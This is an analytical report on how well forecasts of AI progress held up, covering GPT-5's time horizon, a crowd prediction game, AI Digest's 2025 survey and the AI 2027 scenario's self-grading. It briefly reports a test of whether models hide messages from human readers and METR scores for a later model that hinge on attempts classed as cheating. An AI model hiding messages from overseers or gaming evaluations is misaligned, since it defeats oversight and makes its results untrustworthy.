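Greenblatt started from o3, which had come out about four months before GPT-5 was due and had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. On the faster trend since 2024, horizons doubled every four months, which implied three hours for GPT-5. Greenblatt lowered this to 2.75 hours, partly because of early reports about GPT-5 and partly because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than expected. Greenblatt had originally forecast 3.5 hours, having misremembered o3's horizon as two hours, but corrected this before the release.

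METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The LessWrong user tdko listed this beside 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4. The 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes to 25. Without failures caused by problems with the test, GPT-5's 50% horizon would have been 2 hours 41 minutes.

| Forecast of GPT-5's 50% horizon | Value | Against 2h 17m | Against 2h 41m |
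|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement on Grok 4 | 1h 50m | 20% too low | 32% too low |
| o3's horizon, doubling every 210 days | 2h 14m | 2% too low | 17% too low |
| Greenblatt | 2h 45m | 20% too high | 2% too high |
| Wildeford's model | 2h 54m | 27% too high | 8% too high |

The second row uses the long-run doubling time instead of Greenblatt's faster one. Wildeford published the last figure after the result was known, so it deserves less credit than Greenblatt's.

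Greenblatt's forecast was no more accurate than a forecast of no progress when measured against METR's main estimate, but almost perfect against the adjusted estimate. Neither result means much, because METR's range for GPT-5, about one hour to 4.5 hours, includes every forecast in the table. METR wrote in January 2026 that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

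METR's estimate was still precise enough to rule out a huge jump. Greenblatt had written beforehand that a horizon above six hours was plausible but unlikely, and that it would be far above the trend and point to fast progress. Even the top of METR's range was well below six hours.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, were too optimistic. One reader calculated that Greenblatt's forecast of 2.75 hours corresponded to a score of 78% to 80%, but guessed the low 80s. *AI 2027* had predicted an even higher score. OpenAI reported 74.9%. Wildeford found GPT-5 on trend in advanced mathematics but behind Grok 4 on ARC-AGI's puzzles, and concluded that it should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations.

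### The crowd's 7.8 million predictions

Recall, a company that ranks AI systems using a blockchain, collected far more predictions than anyone else through a game called Predict. Its co-founder described the game five days before GPT-5's launch (andrewxhill (2025), in *Show HN*). Players saw GPT-5 matched against one of 50 existing models on a skill, such as writing code or breaking bad news kindly, and voted for the likely winner. They could also propose skills and write test prompts. Recall kept the accepted prompts secret until GPT-5 was out so no company could train on them.

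Recall's *Model Arena* (2025) reports 7.8 million predictions from 158,175 people, who expected GPT-5 to win 72.4% of its matches, but it won 65.8%. Recall's *When 159,973 Humans Predicted AI's Future* calls this "systematic overestimation across domains". However, nearly all of the gap comes from one test, which measured whether a model would hide messages from human readers when told to.

| | Expected GPT-5 wins | Actual GPT-5 wins |
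|---|---|---|
| All eight tests | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Hiding messages from human readers | 72% | 24.4% |
| The other seven, if all eight count equally | 72.5% | 71.7% |

The crowd's forecasts for the other seven tests together were less than a point too high. GPT-5's low score for hiding messages is weak evidence that it was less capable than expected, since a developer might well want its model to refuse that task.

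The crowd's average was good, but its individual predictions showed little knowledge. They were right 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% for picking GPT-5 in every match. On the hidden messages test, 28.8% of users bet against the crowd, and 76.6% of those predictions were correct. Recall asks whether these users understood something special, but GPT-5 lost 75.6% of the matches on that test, so always betting against it would have done almost as well.

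Players also barely distinguished between opponents. In Recall's *Predicted Model Performance* (2025), a snapshot from the day before the launch, they expected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, to beat GPT-5 in 31.4% of matches. They gave Ministral 3B, a tiny model, 24.1%. They also thought Claude Opus 4 was less likely to win than Google's Gemma 3n 4B, which is small enough to run on a phone. Most players probably voted based on the name "GPT-5".

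Players also had a reason to vote quickly. Recall's launch pitch offered rewards for taking part, and the crypto research firm Four Pillars describes economic rewards for players who stayed engaged. The Recall Foundation later reserved some of its cryptocurrency for the 250,000 users with the most points, after removing groups of fake accounts from the list. If any of those accounts played Predict, their predictions may still be among the 7.8 million. People who chose to play a crypto company's game also don't represent the public well. Recall's 0.3-point margin of error doesn't account for any of these problems.

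Recall also had a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI rankings that rely on crowds. It designed and ran both the game and the tests.

Some of the predictions may have been made after the release. The snapshot from 6 August contains 5.65 million, so more than two million came later. Recall says in one place that players voted before GPT-5's release and in another that they voted before its results were public, which could be weeks later. The average was 73.1% in the snapshot and hardly moved afterwards, so late votes can't explain much of the result.

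### Did frequent releases hide the progress?

People expected a leap partly because of the number in GPT-5's name. Evans (2025) blamed the backlash on loose talk of superintelligence and on the name, arguing that the same model would have looked like steady progress if it had been called 4.6. Even Marcus, whose reissued predictions were skeptical, had expected OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable. He called this the prediction he "got most deeply wrong". Wildeford reports a rumor that OpenAI had considered using the name for o1, then o3, then GPT-4.5.

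Epoch AI compared the last two numbered generations and found that the 50% time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. That is about 5.2 doublings in some 33 months, then about 4.6 in 29 months, so the horizon doubled a little faster than every six and a half months in both periods. By this measure, GPT-5 was almost as big a step as GPT-4.

OpenAI released the improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gradually. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and others as intermediate releases. By METR's estimates, little of the total gain came with GPT-5 itself.

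| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 5 minutes | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 9 minutes | 1.8-fold |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1h 32m | 10-fold |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2h 17m | 1.5-fold |

Users who moved straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5's reasoning model got a 15-fold improvement, while those who already used o3 got a 1.5-fold one. OpenAI had also released GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes it as little more than a proof of concept, so GPT-4 still felt new.

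This explains the experts' reaction better than that of the petitioners, who asked for GPT-4o back even though they had the most to gain from GPT-5's greater ability. They cared about GPT-4o's personality, used ChatGPT for things that METR's tasks don't measure, or mostly got GPT-5's fast model.

Epoch AI's comparison also has limits. It measured how far the models had improved, not what users noticed. Except for the time horizon, Epoch AI had to use different benchmarks for the two steps, because the tests that GPT-3 could partly do were nearly saturated by 2025. Epoch AI deliberately chose tests that the earlier model in each pair had struggled with, which makes both steps look large. For three tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used those of later versions, which makes the second step look smaller than it was.

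### What people concluded from GPT-5

After GPT-5 came out, tdko thought it would be the biggest model release of the year. That was wrong by November on METR's chart, when Claude Opus 4.5 raised the record by much more than GPT-5 had.

Two weeks after the launch, Newport asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved so much because of pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. As the gains from pretraining shrank, companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular tasks. Newport expected this to bring better products but no more large leaps in ability.

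Newport's argument that progress was slowing can be scored, even though the question he posed can't. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. The acceleration began around April 2024 and roughly coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. So progress was already speeding up when Newport wrote, and the acceleration began at about the time he says progress slowed.

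Greenblatt also became less confident of rapid progress. Before 2025, Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress might bring eight-hour horizons by that summer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt later explained on the Redwood Research blog that the reason for this change was the whole year's progress, and that GPT-5 was mostly the occasion for it. Wildeford had seen the same result and kept a median of 2033 for artificial general intelligence. The difference makes sense because Greenblatt had given more weight to a sudden surge.

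Greenblatt also predicted that time horizons would double about every 170 days for roughly the next two years. The table applies that rate, starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Model | Date | Horizon at Greenblatt's rate | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3.5 hours | 2h 42m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3.6 hours | 4h 50m |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.8 hours | about 12 hours |
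| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 8.5 hours | 11.3 hours, or over 270 |

METR called the first of these results on trend, and Newport's suspicion looked reasonable for three months after GPT-5, until Opus 4.5 was released. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast episode with METR's David Rein, discusses the Opus 4.5 figure. For Opus 4.6, even the bottom of METR's range, 5.3 hours, was above what Greenblatt's rate implied. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison with GPT-5 is only approximate.

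The last row depends on how METR treats cheating. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) reports that METR got 11.3 hours when it counted attempts it classed as cheating as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Greenblatt's rate was only moderately too slow by the first figure and far too slow by the second, though 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure.

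Newport's argument has held up less well, because large leaps continued, most obviously in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The narrower point that post-training helps some tasks much more than others has held up better. In January 2026, for example, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

By April 2026, Greenblatt had raised the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%, above the original 25% (Greenblatt 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). This doesn't prove that the cut to 15% was a mistake, because GPT-5 was evidence against the fastest scenarios and the models that followed were evidence for faster progress. Nobody can score these probabilities until the end of 2028.

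## How accurate were the forecasts for 2025 as a whole?

Forecasts for 2025 as a whole are better documented than those for GPT-5, which few people had put numbers on in advance. Around New Year, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most of their median forecasts for benchmarks were close, but their median forecast for AI companies' revenue was about half the actual figure. In April, five writers published the scenario *AI 2027*. They later estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the speed they had described, though other ways of averaging their grades give as much as 84%.

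### Who answered the survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). People were arguing at the time about whether AI progress was hitting a wall, and the organizers hoped to record expectations before the results came in. They recruited mainly through posts on X and AI Digest's newsletter. In *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jonas_ (2025) asked readers to encourage well-known commentators on AI to take part.

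Epoch AI analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Of the respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety. The survey therefore shows how well people who already expected fast progress could forecast it, but gives little evidence of what AI researchers in general or the public expected.

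OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The best score jumped from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so people who answered later had a big advantage. Of the 413 people in the final ranking, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the ranks of three of its staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, who came 41st overall but eighth among those who answered before the announcement. So 33 of the 40 people who beat him answered after it.

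### The results

Respondents forecast seven quantities for the end of 2025 and could give an 80% range for each. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges that included the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
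| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

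Respondents were well calibrated on the whole. Across all seven questions, 702 of their 906 ranges (77%) included the result. In Hypermind's 2021 contest, by contrast, both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. However, fewer than 40% of respondents to each question gave a range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was only seven points too high, but it implied a gain of 16 points over o3's score, and the actual gain was nine. Some respondents had argued that reasoning models were especially suited to the benchmark and that companies worked hard to do well on it. Others noted that scores usually rise quickly to saturation once they start climbing. Epoch AI thinks these were sound arguments and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Together, the models it has tested have solved 87% of the problems,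 but no single model has solved that many.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where respondents expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it was tested on. Other respondents said the tasks looked hard and did not extrapolate from the existing trend.

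### How good were the two near-perfect forecasts?

The median forecast for FrontierMath was less than a point from the result, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

The starting and final scores also came from different organizations. OpenAI's own tests put o3 at 24%, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so the gain after o3 was about 22 points on its tests, rather than the 17 points found by comparing the two organizations' scores.

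The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey made a worse forecast later in the year, despite having more information. In May 2025 the analyst expected the best score to be clearly above 50% by December, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both would score close to 75%. But these levels poorly predicted which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The analyst also admits reading too much into o3's sudden jump.

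The other near-perfect forecast was for RE-Bench, which has seven tasks that each give the model working code to improve. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means matching a human expert's solution. The actual result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better. Some respondents hadn't looked closely at the scale, since they forecast more than 1.82, Epoch AI's estimate of the highest possible average.

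The OSWorld result is also uncertain. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. About a tenth of the benchmark's tasks depend on live web data, and its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July, so by the end of the year the test differed from the one respondents had forecast.

### OpenAI's risk levels

Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated four kinds of danger as low, medium, high or critical. AI Digest asked for the probability that each rating would go up a level in 2025.

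| Danger | Change | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No result |
| Model autonomy (such as avoiding shutdown or improving itself) | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

Treated as one person's forecasts, the medians have a Brier score of 0.26 on the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The weapons question accounts for almost two thirds of the total error. The score means little by itself because it covers only three questions.

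OpenAI's rules set out two ways to reach the high level. A model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or it could give meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, in creating a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to come up with truly novel threats, which Epoch AI thinks was right. But they didn't expect models to help non-experts much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done enough to meet that condition. (Superforecasters and biology experts have also underestimated how much models can help with biology.)

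Nobody could score the persuasion question, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. OpenAI also decides the ratings itself, so respondents had to predict both what the models could do and what the company would be willing to say about them.

### Why was the revenue forecast so low?

The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was almost twice the median forecast. Misreading the question probably wasn't the main reason the forecasts were low, though some respondents may have thought it asked for total revenue in 2025, which was much lower than annualized revenue (December's revenue multiplied by twelve). Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full-year total. The survey also gave the starting figure in annualized terms, so anyone who multiplied it by an expected growth rate would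 have produced an annualized forecast.

A better excuse is that the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the revenue figure given in the survey. Applying the same multiple to the newer figure of $6.4 billion gives $21.8 billion, still $8.6 billion below actual revenue. On that basis, the old figure explains 40% of the miss. Epoch AI's own calculation gives a smaller effect. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, which would explain 22% of the miss. Respondents who noticed that the survey's figure dated from August would already have allowed for four extra months of growth, so a newer figure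 would hardly have changed their forecasts.

Most of the error therefore came from respondents expecting too little revenue growth, even though they were already more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone else. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

Forecasters underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by roughly half. A few forecast a share above 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to get far more attention. Epoch AI suspects that most people just picked a small round number, so this error is probably weaker evidence of what they believed than the revenue error.

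The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the slower rate expected by people with long timelines. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Epoch AI also suggests that respondents forecast benchmarks more accurately because they had more data to extrapolate from.

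### Did people with short timelines forecast better?

Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group had an average score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with longer timelines (higher is better). The difference is tiny relative to the range of individual scores on the survey's leaderboard, about −6 to 2, and it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.39).

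This comparison reveals little about long-term forecasts. Only a tenth of respondents expected such AI after 2040, so the "long timelines" group contained few real skeptics. People can also agree on next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over how strongly benchmark progress indicates that AI is getting closer to replacing human workers.

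### Ajeya Cotra's entry

Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and came third in the survey. She published her results in Planned Obsolescence.

Her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark, even though not yet knowing about o3 should have made them too low, if anything. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 alone raised the best score from about 2% to 24%. Her forecasts were reasonably accurate on OpenAI's risk levels and somewhat too high on public concern.

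Her worst forecast was for revenue. She predicted about $17 billion, and her source gives the result as $30.5 billion. She had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion, and at first she thought this explained the error. But then she realized she must have made her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, so the misreading wouldn't have mattered.

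She now suspects that the starting figure was the main reason her forecast was too low. Her forecast was 3.8 times the roughly $4.5 billion she remembered from the survey. Starting from $6.4 billion, the same multiple would have given about $24 billion, which is 21% too low instead of 44%. The old figure accounts for more of her error than of the median respondent's because she expected faster growth.

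Cotra notes that she overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful the models would be, whereas people usually complain that AI forecasts do the opposite. Her high rank shows only that other people made bigger mistakes.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The paper's stated goal was predictive accuracy.

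AI 2027's forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later, so they thought progress would more likely than not be slower than in the scenario. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", for example, was 2030, while the version of their forecasting model that matches the scenario puts it in March 2027. Reaching it in 2030 at a steady pace would mean progress at 33% to 40% of the scenario's speed.

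### How the authors arrived at 65%

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that progress is as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. At 0.5, progress is half as fast, so an event that the scenario places six months after its publication happens a year after it instead.

The paper graded 15 numerical predictions and sorted them into categories, such as computing power and revenue. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on the method, which the paper summarized as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the mean of the 15 grades would have been 0.75 and the median 0.84.

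Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so they raise the overall average of 0.75. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight averaged only about 0.53. Averaging by category keeps the seven from dominating the result.

The authors prefer this method because they were never very unsure about how much computing power companies would have, but were much less sure how capable it would make the models. This reason is sensible, and the method gives them a worse grade than the alternative. But someone who only wants to know how well the scenario's numbers held up could reasonably prefer 0.75 or 0.84.

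The choice also matters because the authors use the multiplier to adjust their future dates. January 2027 is 21 months after *AI 2027* came out, and dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves the date to December 2027. The table applies the same calculation to the scenario's whole period from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Pace | Start (January 2027 in the scenario) | End (December 2027 in the scenario) |
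|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (average of categories) | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | late 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | mid-2028 |

The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the date in the first row later still, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. All these dates depend on AI continuing to lag behind the scenario by the same proportion, which a single year of data can't establish.

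### Which predictions were ahead and which were behind

In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The survey's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark, so the shortfall may reflect unusually slow progress on it rather than slow progress in AI generally.

The revenue forecast was more accurate. The authors expected the leading company to reach $18 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Their forecast was closer than that of the survey's median respondent, though theirs covered one company and the survey's covered three. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than they forecast. It reached $500 billion in October, while the fictional company reached that value in June.

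The result for time horizons depends on which curve the grader uses. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasters' April 2025 model, based on a typical run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The graph they originally shared contained an error and showed a different curve, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

Readers in April 2025 saw the incorrect curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast. The corrected curve is a better test of whether the forecasting model works, and the model did very well on that test. Time horizons still grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, even at 0.66 of the published curve. In August, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024.

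### The dispute over AI's effect on research

The scenario depends most on uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research itself. Uplift was the scenario's worst result, with a multiplier of 0.17. An essay on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the overall 65% hid this failure, because much of it came from measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the 0.17 makes things look worse than they were. When they wrote *AI 2027*, they overestimated how much AI was already helping. They lowered their estimate for early 2025 after METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

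To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the authors thought AI was making research 1.2 times as fast in April and would make it 1.4 times as fast by December. They later conclude that the real figures were 1.0 and 1.2. AI's contribution grew by 0.2, as they expected, but the real December figure is the same as their original estimate for April, so the multiplier is zero.

This is a good reason not to read 0.17 as the speed at which AI's contribution grew. But the forecast was still wrong about how much AI was helping, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it for December. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the prediction and the grade are partly guesswork. Lifland also wrote, confusingly, that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted. That would make the multiplier 0.83, which doesn't fit the forecasters' own description of uplift as far behind the other measures.

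### Claims without numbers

The authors also commented on each claim in the scenario. They had predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants able to order food or fill in a spreadsheet, but that few people would use them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July with an animation of the agent booking a trip, and the product struggled to attract users. They had also predicted that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. By September, Claude Code's annualized revenue exceeded $500 million, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

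AI 2027 was also roughly right about biological weapons. In its scenario, OpenBrain's AI could offer terrorists substantial help with them, and in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic raised their models' biological risk levels.

Other claims did worse:

- **The lead.** OpenBrain was three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The authors now think the leading American companies were within two months of each other.
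- **AI research.** OpenBrain's model was "great at helping with AI research". Real models helped a lot with coding but much less with other parts of research.
- **Slack and Teams.** People were going to give coding agents instructions through these office chat programs. The authors don't think this was especially common.
- **Shocking behavior.** There were going to be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behavior that users deliberately provoked, and users were partly responsible for this incident, so the authors left the verdict open.

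Some of the successes deserve little credit. For example, the paper describes how companies train a chatbot to follow a written set of rules, but it also says that this was already true when it was published.

### Can the authors grade themselves fairly?

The authors published a spreadsheet of their numerical grades and disclosed the higher averages they had decided not to use, so their numbers are fairly easy to check. Their verdicts on the text are harder to check because many are phrases such as "seems fairly accurate".

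A commenter asked how the graders could assess the size of the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading. The commenter also disagreed with the graders for marking as correct the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently". The commenter had taken this to mean retraining on new data every day or week, which didn't happen.

The boldness of the predictions also matters. A commenter on the Second Thoughts essay described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which AI improves more or less normally until early 2027 and another in which it then suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions for 2025 are evidence only for the first story. According to the essay, people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who don't would make similar predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before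 then, but agreed that people might easily miss it.

### Later grades

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's opinion of their scenario rose during 2026. In April they wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo et al., 2026) that AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. On 16 August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland et al., 2026), they put the overall pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

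Part of that increase may come from changes in how they graded. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, probably raised their score, while dropping the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on schedule, probably lowered it. Nobody can tell how much of the increase was real unless both dates are graded by the same method.

By August, the scenario's biggest numerical error was its forecast of public concern, which survey respondents had overestimated too. The AI Futures Project also concluded that the section on mid-2026 was mostly wrong. That section had the Chinese government combining the country's AI companies into a single national effort, which hadn't happened. But the scenario correctly put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, as the gap was about seven months on Epoch AI's capability index.

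Todd's outside comparison in October, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. This isn't fully independent support, because Todd relied on the *AI 2027* authors' own figure of 70% to 90%. But Todd also compared revenue directly. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

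The biggest change, on 10 November, was in AI's effect on research, which had been *AI 2027*'s worst result in February. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

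The forecasters hadn't expected such a large effect. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast gave it less than a 4% chance of happening by November. METR's estimate is very uncertain, though, and METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speedup were 1.3 times, AI's share of it would be much smaller than the forecasters calculated, and the scenario could still be ahead of reality.

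## Do trend lines predict new models better than people do?

Trend lines and people have done about equally well on the few results that both forecast. In the 2022 tournament, participants did no better than an extension of the recent trend. On two benchmarks, a statistical forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly closer than the median answer in AI Digest's survey, but on a third it was much further off. People's forecasts are also hard to separate from trend lines, because careful forecasters usually start from a trend line and adjust it.

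### Extending an exponential

A forecaster who expects time horizons to keep doubling at a steady pace can use

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon of a starting model, t is the time since its release and d is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, so the forecaster fits a line to past models and works out d from its slope.

METR fitted several types of curve to data on models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown, and until one begins, small changes in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling.

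The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models, which raised the implied growth from 10-fold a year to 17-fold. The trend line became steeper because GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% with the new tasks, while the horizons of the GPT-4 versions fell.

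A model can also be ahead of the trend at one success rate and behind it at another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but 27 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizons, three and a half months earlier, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Doubling every four months would have raised these to 4.2 hours and 46 minutes. Even doubling every seven months would have raised the 80% horizon to 36 minutes.

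Saturation is another problem for trend lines. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more. Once models can handle tasks of that length, the next point on the line depends on a handful of tasks.

Fithian found that models moved from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks unusually easily. This happened because tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Someone who measured the doubling time during that period should have expected slower doubling afterward, but by Greenblatt's figures it sped up in 2025.

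### Fitting an S-shaped curve to a benchmark

An exponential is no use for a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%. The usual choice is an S-shaped curve,

y = M / (1 + e^−(at + b))

where y is the score, t is the date, M is the highest possible score, and a and b are numbers fitted to past results. What grows steadily here is the logarithm of the odds, ln(y/(M − y)). Scores therefore rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling.

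Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 20% to 50% in six months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% predicts 80% after another six months and 94% after a year. If a tenth of the problems are faulty and no model can score above 90%, the same two scores give forecasts of 76% and 86%. The early scores don't show which ceiling is right.

### A two-step forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six versions of this approach. The one they chose has two steps. They first predicted the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and then predicted benchmark scores from the ratings:

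R = ct + d

y = M / (1 + e^−(gR + k))

R is the rating, and c, d, g and k are fitted numbers. The first line was fitted only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored, and the second curve was fitted to every model tested.

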